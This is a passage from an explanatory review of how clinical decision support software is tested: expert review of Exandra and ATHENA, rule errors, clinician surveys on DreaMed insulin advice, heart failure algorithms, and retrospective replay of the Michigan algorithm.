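| All | 556/950 (58.5%) | 894/936 | 95.5% |

Grechuta and colleagues give several reasons for the shift. The reviewers had first seen the advice on a simplified screen. Some thought that two cholesterol drugs listed together, a statin and ezetimibe, were interchangeable. Because each case covered one chapter, some reviewers wondered why necessary treatments from other chapters were missing. Many rejections concerned minor discrepancies, which were not grounds for a "no" under the study's protocol. Some reviewers had relied on their own interpretation or on newer data instead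 of the guideline's literal wording. In the interviews, the researchers referred them back to the guideline.

Most of these reasons are believable, and reviewers who misread a screen should be able to correct their answers. But an expert who rejects advice because of newer evidence may be right about the patient, and changing that "no" to "yes" shows only that the software follows its guideline. The 95.5% is therefore best read as agreement with the guideline after the developer had explained the product.

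### Problems with the 95.5%

The interviews could only raise the number of accepted cases, because nobody reopened the 556 that reviewers had accepted at first. Some of those may have been wrong. Of the 50 altered cases, reviewers accepted six (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 24%), rejected 35 and were unsure about nine. They may have missed errors in the genuine cases at a similar rate, or at a higher rate if real errors are harder to spot than ones that researchers planted.

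The interviews did not cover the altered cases, so nobody knows how many of the 35 correct rejections would have become acceptances after the same demonstration and discussion. Including them would have shown whether the interviews cleared up misunderstandings or simply persuaded reviewers. The study's definition of "accuracy" also counts an accepted altered case as a success, though the 95.5% figure does not use that definition.

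Leaving out the unresolved cases made little difference. Counting the ten "not sure" cases as not accepted lowers the result to 94.5%, and adding the four missing ones lowers it to 94.1%.

The target was at least 90% acceptance in every chapter, and the antiplatelet chapter missed it with 87.1%. It started with the highest acceptance but ended with the lowest because its reviewers changed only 6 of 22 contested cases to "yes", compared with 332 of 372 in the other chapters. Each reviewer judged 50 or 100 cases, so only about two people can have judged the antiplatelet cases, and the low score may partly reflect how firmly they held their views. Chance could also explain the miss, since the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 92%.

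Sixteen reviewers judged 50 cases each and two judged 100 each, for a total of 1,000. Each case therefore had only one reviewer, so the study could not measure agreement between experts. The reviewers also saw Exandra's advice before giving their opinion, which may have made them more likely to accept it than if they had first chosen a treatment themselves.

The study hardly measured how often the software omitted advice it should have given. Reviewers could object that a treatment was missing, but because each case covered only one chapter, they could not know whether another chapter would have recommended it. No reviewer judged the full advice for a complete patient, so the results provide no estimate of sensitivity. According to Boehringer Ingelheim's *Exandra Terms of Use*, guideline experts have validated the tool's accuracy, but the tool does not provide complete information on drug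 interactions and contraindications.

Boehringer Ingelheim, which developed Exandra and funded the study, also sells the diabetes drug empagliflozin. Empagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, one of the heart- and kidney-protecting drug classes that Exandra emphasises. Guidelines also recommend these classes, and nothing in the results suggests that the company biased the advice. But four of the seven authors were its employees, and one of them led the study design and coordinated the data analysis. The result rose by 37 percentage points after interviews, so readers need to know that the interviewers had no stake in it. A second outside panel that saw the full product from the start would have been more convincing.

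Reviewers found faults worth fixing but reported no major safety problems. The guideline grouped symptomatic high blood glucose with metabolic decompensation, a dangerous loss of control over the body's chemistry. After discussion with Diabetes Canada's experts, the developers separated the two conditions, and Exandra now recommends insulin without metformin for decompensation. The team fixed the most important faults before release and left others for later updates. The 95.5% figure is for the version before these fixes.

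### ATHENA for hypertension

The ATHENA team instead had an expert write down the treatment options without starting from the software's answer. They drew 100 cases from real patient data, 20 from each of five groups, such as patients with heart failure or uncomplicated hypertension. A general physician with no previous role in the project studied the guideline and a plain-English document describing ATHENA's rules. The physician then listed every drug change the guideline allowed for each patient, and the team compared this list with ATHENA's.

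This method can reveal missing advice, because the physician's list may include options that the software left out. Among the 92 eligible patients, ATHENA made 181 recommendations and the physician made 184. Despite the similar totals, the lists differed on 27 recommendations. Goldstein gives the causes:

| Cause of the difference | Number |
|---|---|
| ATHENA listed more of the valid options than the physician | 15 |
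| The physician misread pharmacists' shorthand in the record | 8 |
| The plain-English rules were ambiguous | 3 |
| A written rule was missing from the software | 1 |

Only one of the 27 differences between the physician and the software came from a coding fault. If the team had assumed the physician was right, they would have blamed the software for all 27. The published abstract, *Offline Testing of the ATHENA Hypertension Decision Support System Knowledge Base*, gives a total of 19, which matches the table without the eight misread entries.

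The physician's free comments were as useful as the comparison. Three comments identified situations that the developers had not realised were outside ATHENA's scope. For example, ATHENA treated sotalol as a blood pressure drug, although some patients take it to control heart rhythm. Seven other comments concerned limits that the developers knew about but had not written down, including that ATHENA did not handle dose reductions. The team made three updates to the rules.

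Goldstein quotes a textbook's view that a successful test is one that finds errors. The ATHENA test succeeded by that standard, though it involved only one physician, and another might have produced a different list.

### ATHENA for opioid therapy

The same group later adapted ATHENA to advise on opioids for chronic pain. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* describes about 30 meetings over nine months to turn the guideline into rules. Clinicians and researchers then compared the software's advice with real patients' records and found many errors. Often, the data the software extracted from the record lacked important information, or the team had coded a medical concept wrongly, so the planned advice never appeared. Less often, a patient was in a situation that nobody had anticipated.

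Three of the guideline's authors then reviewed the plain-English rules instead of individual cases. The team revised the system and asked them to review the rules again. The table shows how often they agreed with each kind of rule.

| Rules about | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dose | 93% | 43% |
| Titration | 89% | 89% |
| Switching drugs | 100% | 100% |
| Stopping treatment | 28% | 100% |
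| Medical contraindications | 80% | 69% |
| Which patients the system covers | 66% | 100% |

In the first round, the guideline authors objected to rules that were stricter than they had intended. The guideline covered pain not caused by cancer, so the developers had excluded everyone with a cancer diagnosis. The authors pointed out that a patient with cancer may also have chronic back pain. They also disagreed among themselves about whether a diagnosis of substance abuse or mental illness should lead the software to advise stopping opioids.

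A larger problem was that the record often lacked the information needed to choose between raising, lowering and stopping an opioid, which depends on how the patient is functioning and what the patient wants. The developers therefore changed the software to show all the options, with dosing instructions and the reasons for and against each, instead of a single best guess. This made the advice more acceptable but left less to test, because the software no longer made a choice for reviewers to judge.

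Agreement on starting doses fell from 93% to 43% because one omission affected many rules, not because the rules had become much worse. One author noticed that many short-acting opioids come combined with paracetamol or an anti-inflammatory drug, which patients might already be taking from a pharmacy. A small change of wording resolved the objection, but the omission could have led to overdoses, and reviewers had missed it in the first round.

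A panel may reach agreement over repeated rounds partly because some experts drop out. In *Designing and validating a clinical decision support algorithm for diabetic nephroprotection*, 17 experts reviewed 54 statements about drugs that protect the kidneys of older people with diabetes. They agreed on 35. The researchers revised the other 19, added justifications and asked again. After the third round, the panel had agreed on all 54, but only nine experts remained, and some of the eight who had left may still have disagreed.

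### Warfarin advice in Brazil

Many developers never get outside review. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* (Marcolino, Rezende and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps Brazilian primary care staff manage warfarin. It has 210 messages: 133 on drug interactions, 70 on doses, five of general guidance and two on bleeding. One dose rule applies when a patient's INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, is between 1.51 and 1.79 and the target is 2 to 3. If the patient has taken the drug as prescribed and diet does not explain the result, the software suggests considering a 10% increase in the weekly dose.

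An internal team of a physician, a pharmacist, a dentist and two medical students typed prepared cases into the software and checked whether the expected messages appeared. Most of the errors they found were misplaced parentheses and connectors in the rules, along with spelling mistakes.

A misplaced parenthesis can change who receives a warning. One of the Brazilian rules concerns carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that weakens warfarin's effect. When a patient stops carbamazepine or takes less of it, the INR can rise and bleeding becomes more likely. The logic should be:

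warfarin AND carbamazepine AND (dose reduced OR drug stopped)

Without the parentheses, most programming languages group the ANDs first:

(warfarin AND carbamazepine AND dose reduced) OR drug stopped

The second version would warn about carbamazepine whenever a patient stopped any drug. A test case in which a patient on warfarin reduces carbamazepine would not reveal this fault, because both versions give the warning. The testers would need a case in which a patient stops a different drug and should receive no warning. Test sets therefore need to include cases that should not produce a warning.

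The Brazilian tests were mainly verification, because they compared the system's messages with the team's own decision tree. Marcolino and colleagues also tried an earlier version with 514 patients over 4,022 consultations, but it gave no advice, so those consultations tested only data entry and usability. After the internal tests, pharmacists used the full system with patients. They could ignore its suggestions, but most had not routinely monitored warfarin patients before and may have struggled to recognise bad ones.

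### Fresh cases after repairs

Niazkhani, Fereidoni and colleagues (2020), in *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice*, tested software that compares transplant patients' prescriptions with their laboratory results and warns doctors when a drug needs a different dose, a blood test or a replacement. They used 250 invented patients and data from 100 real ones. At first the software had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 96%, measured against the team's own rules. The team fixed the faults and kept testing until both figures reached 100%.

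The team stopped only when they found no more errors, so they were certain to reach a final score of 100% if they kept going long enough. That score shows that they repaired the faults they had found, but not how many others remained.

Suppose a program has 20 faults, each affecting one in 500 patients, with no patient affected by more than one. A set of 350 cases has about an even chance of exposing any particular fault, so the developers find and repair about ten. The program now scores 100% on those cases, but the remaining ten faults still cause wrong advice for 2% of patients. A new set of 350 cases would include about seven of these patients on average.

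Repairs can also be too narrow. A programmer might correct the advice for a patient whose potassium is 5.8 without noticing that the same fault affects everyone above 5.5. Developers therefore need the old cases to check that a repair has not broken anything, and new cases to estimate how often the repaired software is wrong. Exandra's outside reviewers received new cases after the internal repairs, so their results are more informative than the perfect score from the internal review.

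New cases must also test the important rules. The rules for 17 of the 27 drugs in the transplant software depended on kidney function. Among the 100 real patients, the software correctly gave 249 alerts about monitoring, seven about the liver and four about pregnancy, but none about kidney function. Only the invented patients could therefore have tested whether a kidney alert would appear when needed and give the right dose.

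Experts have limited time to review new cases after every repair, and some researchers now use language models as reviewers. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) tested four such models on drug advice for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. Language models had also written the advice, so the results may not carry over to rule-based systems. Without a checklist for each patient, the models' average scores were between 74 and 78 out of 100 on all seven questions about the advice. With a checklist that three diabetes specialists had validated, scores were lower, and the gap between advice written with and without reference documents was 1.8 to 5.1 times as wide. Even if language models replaced the experts who judge the advice, experts would therefore still have to decide what a good answer must contain for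 each patient.

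## The same cases given to several clinicians

Exandra's reviewers saw its advice before they judged it. Researchers can instead give several clinicians the same patient data and ask each to choose a treatment without seeing the software's advice. They then compare the clinicians' answers with one another and with the software's. The comparison between clinicians shows how often software could agree with all of them. If two specialists give the same answer in only half of cases, no software can match both of them 90% of the time.

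### Three surveys on insulin

Advisor Pro, made by the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, advises doctors on three insulin pump settings for people with type 1 diabetes: the basal rate (the steady background supply of insulin), the carbohydrate ratio (which sets the dose for a meal) and the correction factor (which sets the extra dose for a high glucose reading). Researchers describe the software as artificial intelligence, not as a set of written rules, but the same kind of test works for both.

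In *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes* (2018), Nimri, Dassau and colleagues gave 26 physicians from 16 centres three weeks of pump and glucose data from each of 15 children and young adults. Each physician proposed new settings. For each patient, setting and hour of the day, the researchers recorded whether the physician had raised, lowered or kept the insulin dose, which gave 1,080 points for comparing any two physicians, or a physician and the software.

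A second survey, published in 2020, involved 17 physicians from 11 countries and 15 data sets from patients who measured their glucose with a meter. For this survey, *Adjustment of insulin pump settings in Type 1 diabetes management* (Nimri, Oron and colleagues) also reports the average difference in the size of the changes.

| Measure | Who is compared | Basal rate | Carbohydrate ratio | Correction factor |
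|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, 2018 | Two physicians | 41% | 45% | 45.5% |
| | Software and physician | 41.5% | 48% | 43.5% |
| Opposite directions, 2018 | Two physicians | 12% | 9.5% | 10% |
| | Software and physician | 10% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Same direction, 2020 | Two physicians | 51.8% | 54.2% | 49.8% |
| | Software and physician | 49.5% | 55.3% | 47.6% |
| Difference in size, 2020 (percentage points) | Two physicians | 17.1 | 14.6 | 23.9 |
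| | Software and physician | 11.7 | 10.1 | 25.5 |

In the remaining comparisons in the 2018 paper, one side changed the dose and the other kept it. The paper's table gives the 3.5% for the carbohydrate ratio, but its text gives it for the correction factor. The paper does not report kappa, so it is unclear how much of the agreement is due to chance. Physicians choosing at random among three options would agree a third of the time.

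Physicians at the same centre did not agree much more than physicians at different centres. At the three centres that supplied several physicians, colleagues agreed on the direction of adjustment at 48% to 52% of points. Senior physicians agreed no more than trainees did. Some physicians raised insulin by as much as 150%, while safety limits in Advisor Pro kept its changes small.

The third survey tested Endo.Digital, another DreaMed product, which advises people who inject insulin several times a day. *Comparison of Insulin Dose Adjustments Made by Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support Systems* (2022) compares it with 20 physicians on 17 cases. The software agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another on all three settings (P < 0.001), and contradicted them no more often than they contradicted one another (P ≤ 0.004), according to the abstract, which gives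 no percentages. The software's changes were consistently smaller than the physicians'.

All three papers have authors from DreaMed. Eight of the 2018 paper's authors owned shares in the company, including four of the 26 physicians whose answers served as the comparison. These four did not see the software's advice, so they could not have copied it. The 2018 paper also reports 351 pairs of physicians, but 26 physicians form only 325 pairs. The researchers may have counted the software as a 27th physician, which would give 351, though the 26 extra pairs would hardly change the averages.

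### The argument from physicians' disagreement

Patients already get different doses depending on which physician they see, and most people consider this acceptable. If the software's doses differ from physicians' doses no more than physicians' doses differ from one another, following its advice should be no more dangerous than seeing a different physician.

Nimri and colleagues turned this argument into a non-inferiority test, which asks whether one thing is worse than another by more than a set margin. They ranked the pairs of physicians by how often they agreed. The software passed if its average agreement with physicians was reliably higher than that of the pair a quarter of the way up the ranking. They used the same method for opposite advice, except that the software's rate had to be lower than that of the pair three-quarters of the way up. The software passed both tests on all three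 settings.

The FDA accepted this reasoning as part of the case for Advisor Pro. Its 2018 decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro*, covers a survey of nine physicians and a study of 13 patients. The FDA concluded that experts' advice differed from the software's and from each other's "to similar degrees", although the software's correction factors differed from the physicians'. It counted the two studies as support for safety but said they could not show definitively whether patients benefit. In 2021, the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* cited another expert survey to support extending the software to people who inject insulin.

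### What average agreement can hide

A program whose advice resembles a typical physician's may repeat that physician's mistakes. When many specialists favoured tight glucose control in intensive care, software with a tight target would have closely matched their advice. The 2018 survey did not test whether anyone's settings improved patients' glucose.

The test also gets easier to pass as physicians disagree more, because their disagreement sets the margin. If the scores of the physician pairs followed a bell curve, software could have passed on the basal rate with about 36% agreement and opposite advice at about 16% of points. Even a useless program that always advised "no change" might pass. The published figures imply that physicians kept the dose unchanged at between a third and two-thirds of the points, so this program would have agreed with them that often and would never have advised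 the opposite of what a physician wanted.

Averages can hide rare dangerous advice too. Suppose a program matched Advisor Pro's 2020 results for the basal rate, except that at one point in 100 its change was 300 percentage points away from the physicians'. Its average difference would rise from 11.7 to about 14.6 percentage points, which is still less than the 17.1 between physicians. The figures for direction might not change, because a 20% increase and a 320% increase count as full agreement.

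Such an error would also reach more patients than one physician's error, because the software gives the same wrong advice for every patient with the same data. When a physician misjudges one patient's dose, a colleague may correct it at the next visit.

The physicians in these surveys also had less information than usual, because they could not ask patients about exercise, stress or alcohol. Nimri and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians' level of agreement might have been different with this information. If the missing information led physicians to make different guesses, it also made the test easier for the software to pass.

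### When no better standard exists

The main argument for using surveys is that nobody knows the right answer for these patients. There is no uniform guideline for pump settings, so researchers cannot check the advice against a guideline as they did for Exandra. Specialists cannot agree on a correct answer, so if software had to match one, every specialist would fail the same test. A trial can measure what happens to patients, but it takes months and cannot be repeated for every new version.

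The software also agreed with physicians where they agreed with one another. In one 2018 case, where correction doses had repeatedly failed to bring a patient's glucose down, Advisor Pro and 92% of physicians lowered the correction factor, which increases the dose. One case proves little, but cases where physicians nearly all agree are the most informative part of such a survey, because the software is much more likely to be wrong when it departs from their view than when it takes one side of an even split.

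The defence justifies a cautious trial but does not replace one. In a later randomised trial, summarised in *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, patients whose physicians used the software spent no less time in the target glucose range than those whose physicians adjusted the insulin themselves. The surveys could have given better evidence of safety from the same data by listing every case in which the software contradicted nearly all the physicians or advised a larger increase than any of them.

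### Heart failure

Physicians differ even when a detailed guideline exists. In *Differences in provider approach to initiating and titrating guideline directed medical therapy*, Cordwin, Guidi and colleagues (2024) asked 127 American cardiologists and 68 general physicians about 20 invented patients with heart failure. One was a 48-year-old man with mild symptoms and a blood pressure of 105/65, who took the beta-blocker carvedilol and 20 mg of lisinopril a day. Physicians could raise the carvedilol dose, replace the lisinopril with sacubitril/valsartan, add one of three other treatments or make none of these changes.

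| Choice, where the question offered it | Cardiologists | General physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Make any change | 92% | 82% |
| Start sacubitril/valsartan | 64% | 48% |
| Raise sacubitril/valsartan | 55% | 34% |
| Raise a beta-blocker | 22% | 16% |
| Adjust an ACE inhibitor or similar drug | 15% | 15% |

The same software could therefore seem too cautious compared with cardiologists and too aggressive compared with general physicians. However, different answers in this survey did not necessarily mean that physicians disagreed, because each could choose only one option. A physician who added a drug might also have wanted to raise the beta-blocker two weeks later. Software that lists every suitable change needs a reference standard that does the same, like the one the physician wrote for the ATHENA hypertension test.

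Physicians' answers about invented patients also overstate what they do in practice. Cordwin and colleagues cite a registry in which fewer than 30% of patients were on the target dose of each main drug. A physician answering about an invented patient doesn't have to consider a drug's cost, arrange blood tests or persuade a reluctant patient.

Two studies compared rule-based advice with specialists' opinions. Chen, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *An AI-Based Heart Failure Treatment Adviser System*, coded the American guideline as logical rules and ran them on 21 real and 10 simulated patients. Cardiologists agreed with 176 of the 187 recommendations (94%), disagreed with 11 and found eight that the software had missed. These cardiologists were co-authors of the paper and had supplied the patients' data. Chen and colleagues give four reasons for the differences:

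- **Missing test results.** The software would not recommend an aldosterone antagonist, which can raise potassium, without potassium and kidney results. Some cardiologists assumed that missing results were normal.
- **Personal judgement.** One cardiologist rejected digoxin because the patient's potassium was below 4, although the guideline has no such rule.
- **Knowledge from outside the guideline.** The software did not recommend an anticoagulant for a patient with a clot in the heart, because the heart failure guideline does not cover it.
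- **Missing history.** The software recommended an anticoagulant for a patient who had bled inside the skull, which the notes did not mention.

The last recommendation could have killed the patient, but it counts the same in the total of 11 as the debatable advice on digoxin. Chen and colleagues write that more detailed rules could easily fix the discordant advice. That may be true for the clot, but a rule about bleeding can't work if the bleeding is not in the record.

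The software also found 26 valid treatments that the patients' own cardiologists had missed, and left out five that the cardiologists had prescribed against the guideline. If the researchers had used the cardiologists' prescriptions as the reference standard, they would have counted all 31 improvements as errors.

Weerts and Brunner-La Rocca turned the European heart failure guideline into flowcharts that a computer can follow, then tested the software on 72 invented patients (*Developing an artificial intelligence–based decision engine for disease-modifying therapy in heart failure*, 2023). All but three recommendations matched the choices of one independent specialist. The paper reports this as 94% agreement, but three differences in 72 would give 96%, so the calculation may have left out some patients. All the recommendations followed the guideline, including the three that differed from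 the specialist's choice. A second specialist might have agreed with the software on those three, or disagreed with it on others.

### Prescribing indicators in the NHS

Simple written rules can also flag prescriptions that are correct for the patient. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested a language model, but it also checked a set of fixed prescribing indicators, which are rules that flag risky prescriptions, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer. An experienced clinician reviewed 73 patients flagged by the indicators and agreed that 51 of them (70%, 95% interval roughly 59% to 79%) needed action on the flagged problem.

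| Indicator | Clinician agreed |
|---|---|
| Diltiazem or verapamil with heart failure | 6/6 |
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller with peptic ulcer | 9/9 |
| Methotrexate without folic acid | 7/9 |
| Warfarin with an antibiotic | 7/10 |
| Combined hormonal contraceptive with severe obesity | 6/9 |
| Beta-blocker with asthma | 6/10 |
| Antipsychotic with dementia | 5/9 |
| Methotrexate without a liver test | 5/10 |

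The clinician always agreed about the two drug combinations at the top, which doctors should almost never prescribe. The clinician agreed much less often about missing liver tests and antipsychotics in dementia, where the decision depends more on the patient's circumstances. In 20 of the 22 disagreements, the clinician found a different problem that needed attention. The indicators were therefore good at finding patients who needed a review, even when they flagged the wrong problem.

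Indicators also miss prescribing issues they weren't written to detect. Normand and colleagues estimate, from a sample of patients not flagged by any indicator, that about 42% of such patients had a prescribing issue that needed action.

One clinician made all these judgements while looking at the language model's output. To estimate how much seeing the output affected them, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. Its answers varied so much that they expected agreement of at most 88% on whether a patient had a problem. The clinician agreed with the displayed answer in 96% of cases, which suggests that seeing it influenced the judgement. It may also have influenced the verdicts on the indicators.

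### One expert, a majority or a panel

Using a single expert as the reference standard costs the least, but when the expert and the software disagree, the result doesn't show which was wrong. Researchers who use one expert therefore need to investigate every disagreement, as the ATHENA team did.

A majority vote removes some individual mistakes. If three experts are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right in about 90%. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistake because they trained together or rely on the same flawed guideline. If each is right in only 40% of difficult cases, the majority is right in about 35%, which is worse than one expert.

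Voting also makes a divided group look certain. Suppose 14 of 26 physicians raise a patient's basal rate, nine keep it and three lower it. Pairs of these physicians would agree 40% of the time and change the rate in opposite directions 13% of the time, much like the physicians in the 2018 survey. The vote makes "raise" the right answer and counts "keep" as an error, although nine physicians chose it. If two of the 14 changed their minds, no option would have a majority. The result can also depend on who votes. In the heart failure survey, most answers from cardiologists favoured raising the dose of sacubitril/valsartan, but most answers from general physicians did not.

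A consensus panel discusses the cases, so members can correct mistakes that would otherwise be counted as votes. A member who notices the bleed inside the skull can tell the others, and they will probably all stop the anticoagulant. But discussion also gives senior or stubborn members more influence, and a panel may agree because dissenters have left, as may have happened on the kidney-protection panel.

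Panel members can avoid some of these problems by writing down their answers before they meet, discussing only the cases on which they differ, and publishing the first votes beside the final decision. For dosing, they can also agree on a range of acceptable doses and a limit beyond which a dose is dangerous. If the panel prefers 15 mg, for example, a recommendation of 10 mg would count as acceptable and one of 80 mg as a dangerous error. If the panel cannot agree on a range for some patients, the researchers should report those cases separately instead of dropping them.

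## Replay on past patient records

In a retrospective replay, researchers run the rules on past records and compare the advice with what clinicians did next or what happened to the patients. Replay is cheap, puts nobody at risk and can cover thousands of real visits. Its weakness is the reference standard, because clinicians disagree too often for one doctor's past prescription to be treated as the right answer.

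### Rebuilding a past visit

A replay usually goes through each patient's visits in order:

1. Collect the drugs, doses, test results and allergies that a clinician could have seen at the visit, and hide everything later.
2. Run the rules and store the advice.
3. Find the patient's treatment at the next visit.
4. Check whether the clinician made the advised change, with the same drug and in the same direction.
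5. Move to the next visit and start again with the record as it stood then.

Mistakes are easy to make at the first step. Suppose the invented woman on 5 mg of lisinopril gives blood on the morning she sees her doctor, and the laboratory reports a potassium of 5.8 after she has gone home. A replay that sorts results by date alone will use the 5.8 and advise halving the dose. During the visit, the doctor could see only last week's 4.6, so the software's advice looks more cautious than the doctor's because it used a result the doctor did not yet have. Diagnoses that staff enter after a patient leaves hospital cause the same problem.

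Hospital stays have no separate visits, so researchers must divide them some other way. Somsak (2023), in *Performance of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms Related to Renal Drug Dose Adjustments*, split each stay at a Swiss hospital into segments, starting a new one whenever there was a new kidney blood result or the drug dose changed.

### Matching advice to the next change

Researchers also have to decide how long to wait for a matching change. In *Clinical decision support system supported interventions in hospitalized older patients*, Zwietering, Linkens and colleagues (2024) followed medication alerts for a week in 3,574 patients at a Dutch hospital. For most of the 20 most common rules, the share of alerts that had cleared was highest on day 4 or 5, so a one-day window would have missed many changes.

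A longer window also picks up changes unrelated to the advice. For most of the Dutch rules, alerts cleared about as often without a pharmacist's intervention as with one. By day 2, for example, 69% of potassium alerts without an intervention had cleared, compared with 74% of those with one. Potassium can return to normal by itself, and doctors often notice a problem unprompted.

Prescribing logs can mislead too, by overstating how often doctors accept advice. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) found that emergency doctors in Seoul often deleted an order after an alert and then reissued it within 48 hours. In a log, the deletion looks like accepted advice. The team's earlier study, which used logs alone, put the override rate at 61.9%, but their review of patients' records put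 it at 92.9%. Part of the increase may have come from a new set of rules and from the review's focus on 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode.

### The Michigan replay

Dorsch and colleagues ran the University of Michigan's heart failure algorithm on data from two completed trials. One of them, GUIDE-IT, had tested whether a blood marker of heart strain could guide treatment. Its 894 patients had up to 11 visits over two years, and staff recorded drugs, doses, blood pressure, heart rate, potassium and creatinine at each visit. Dorsch and colleagues replayed only visits with no missing inputs, which left 5,733 visits by 883 patients. The replay therefore could not show how the algorithm handles a blank potassium result.

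The table covers visits for which the researchers could check the patient's treatment at the next visit. ARBs (angiotensin receptor blockers) are closely related to ACE inhibitors, and MRA stands for mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist.

| Possible change | Visits assessed | Algorithm advised it | Clinician had made it by the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start an ACE inhibitor or ARB | 908 | 480 (53%) | 100 of 480 (21%) |
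| Raise an ACE inhibitor or ARB | 3,025 | 1,475 (49%) | 358 of 1,475 (24%) |
| Start a beta-blocker | 146 | 51 (35%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Raise a beta-blocker | 2,942 | 1,158 (39%) | 426 of 1,158 (37%) |
| Start an MRA | 2,088 | 1,421 (68%) | 224 of 1,421 (16%) |

Overall, clinicians made about a quarter of the advised changes (1,137 of 4,585). Dorsch and colleagues regard the rest as opportunities to improve treatment and conclude that the algorithm accurately identified suitable patients.

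The counts support that conclusion less than they seem to. Dorsch and colleagues do not report how often clinicians started an ACE inhibitor or ARB at the 428 visits where the algorithm did not advise it. If clinicians also did so at 21% of those visits, the advice would be unrelated to their decisions. Patients for whom the algorithm advised starting one of these drugs did have higher blood pressure than the others (128 against 109 on average) and better kidney function. But the rules use blood pressure and creatinine to select patients, so these differences mainly confirm that the code works.

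Clinicians also could not have followed some of the advice. About 16% of the advice to raise an ACE inhibitor or ARB was to switch to sacubitril/valsartan, which was not available during the trial, according to the paper. Another 5% came from the drugs recorded only as "other". If the same proportions held at the assessed visits, clinicians raised the dose at about 31% of the visits where they could have, rather than 24%.

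Finally, the table counts visits rather than patients. If a doctor has decided that a patient should not take an MRA, the algorithm may still recommend one at ten visits, and the replay will record ten missed opportunities. A doctor who prefers to change one drug at a time will also seem to ignore good advice whenever the algorithm lists several changes at once.

### Missed treatment or wrong advice

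The algorithm advised starting an ACE inhibitor or ARB at 480 visits, and in 380 of these cases the patient was still not taking one at the next visit. Either the clinicians missed a useful treatment or the algorithm gave unsuitable advice, and the trial data cannot show how often each happened.

Prescribing inertia probably explains part of the gap. Ng's 2023 editorial on the Michigan study, *Clinical Decision Support Tools for Optimizing Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy for Heart Failure*, cites a registry in which most patients had no drug added or dose raised despite no obvious contraindication. *Perceived risk profile and treatment optimization in heart failure* reports that low blood pressure, high potassium and poor kidney function do not fully explain low doses.

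But clinicians often have good reasons that a short list of inputs leaves out. In *Polypharmacy and Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy Initiation Among Adults Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, 46% of patients who were not taking an ACE inhibitor or an alternative had a contraindication, as did 41% of those not taking an MRA and 19% of those not taking a beta-blocker. The Michigan rules would catch some of these contraindications through the potassium and creatinine results, but they would be less likely to detect that a patient had already tried a drug. *Using Electronic Health Record Data to Identify and Prioritize Patients With Heart Failure* (Unlu, Blood and colleagues, 2023) found that 801 of 1,771 (45%) patients who seemed eligible for better treatment had previously stopped at least one of the recommended drugs. Unless someone has recorded an intolerance, software that reads only current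 prescriptions will advise starting the drug again.

Ng adds that the algorithm uses fixed cut-offs and ignores trends. It treats a potassium of 4.9 the same way whether it has been steady for a year or was 4.2 last month, although the clinical meaning differs. The algorithm also had no advice on lowering or stopping a drug when potassium was high. The replay could therefore count dose increases that clinicians might have missed, but it could not test whether the software would respond to a dangerous dose.

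To find out which explanation is right, clinicians would have to read the notes for a random sample of the 380 visits, as well as samples of the 100 visits where the clinician started the drug and the 428 where the algorithm did not advise it. At least two reviewers should judge each visit independently, before they see the advice or the next prescription. They would look for earlier side effects, dizziness, a patient's refusal or a plan to change another drug first.

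Suppose the reviewers agreed with all 100 starts and found a sound reason for withholding the drug at 152 of the other 380 visits. The advice would then have been right at 328 of the 480 visits, a positive predictive value of 68%. The value would be 21% if the next prescription were the reference standard, and 100% if every unfollowed recommendation were assumed to be a missed treatment.

In Seoul, Park and colleagues reviewed the notes for 382 alerts. Three clinicians considered only 28 (7%) of the alerts appropriate for the patient and judged 340 of the 355 overrides justified. These were mostly dose alerts that doctors were known to override, so heart failure advice might be appropriate much more often, but the result shows that counting every override as a missed treatment can be very wrong.

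Chart review also has limits. The Seoul reviewers' agreement (kappa) was 0.47 on whether an alert was appropriate and 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was appropriate, although kappa tends to be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. *Guideline-directed medical therapy for HFrEF* notes that clinicians differ widely on what counts as intolerance, and that many contraindications come from trial exclusion criteria rather than evidence of harm. Some notes will give no reason, and reviewers should count those visits separately.

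### The medication optimization score

The Michigan algorithm also calculates a score from 0% to 100%, which rises as a patient takes more of the recommended drugs at higher doses. A patient on low doses of a beta-blocker and lisinopril scores 22%, and a patient on higher doses of both scores 56%. A patient on high doses of both who also takes an MRA scores 89%.

Dorsch and colleagues tested whether patients with higher scores did better. They also used a second trial, HF-ACTION, a study of exercise training with usable data from only the first visit of 2,130 patients. They reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. In GUIDE-IT, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death or a hospital admission for heart failure was 0.41 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.80), a 59% lower rate of events. In HF-ACTION, the ratio for death or admission from any cause was 0.61 (0.44 to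 0.84).

These figures apply to a change in the score from 0% to 100%, and real changes in treatment move the score much less. If a patient's other drugs are at full dose, raising lisinopril from 2.5 to 40 mg increases the score from 78% to 89%. Dorsch and colleagues write that those 11 points "would lead to" about a 9% lower risk. They give the same figure for doubling a dose of the beta-blocker carvedilol, which adds the same 11 points. Ng points out that they did not examine the link between score and outcomes separately for each drug class, so the score may not help a clinician choose which drug to change first.

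### Why the score cannot show cause and effect

"Would lead to" is justified only if the drugs caused the difference. But sicker patients often cannot tolerate full doses, and they are more likely to die or enter hospital whatever they take. Severity of illness is therefore a confounder, a third factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

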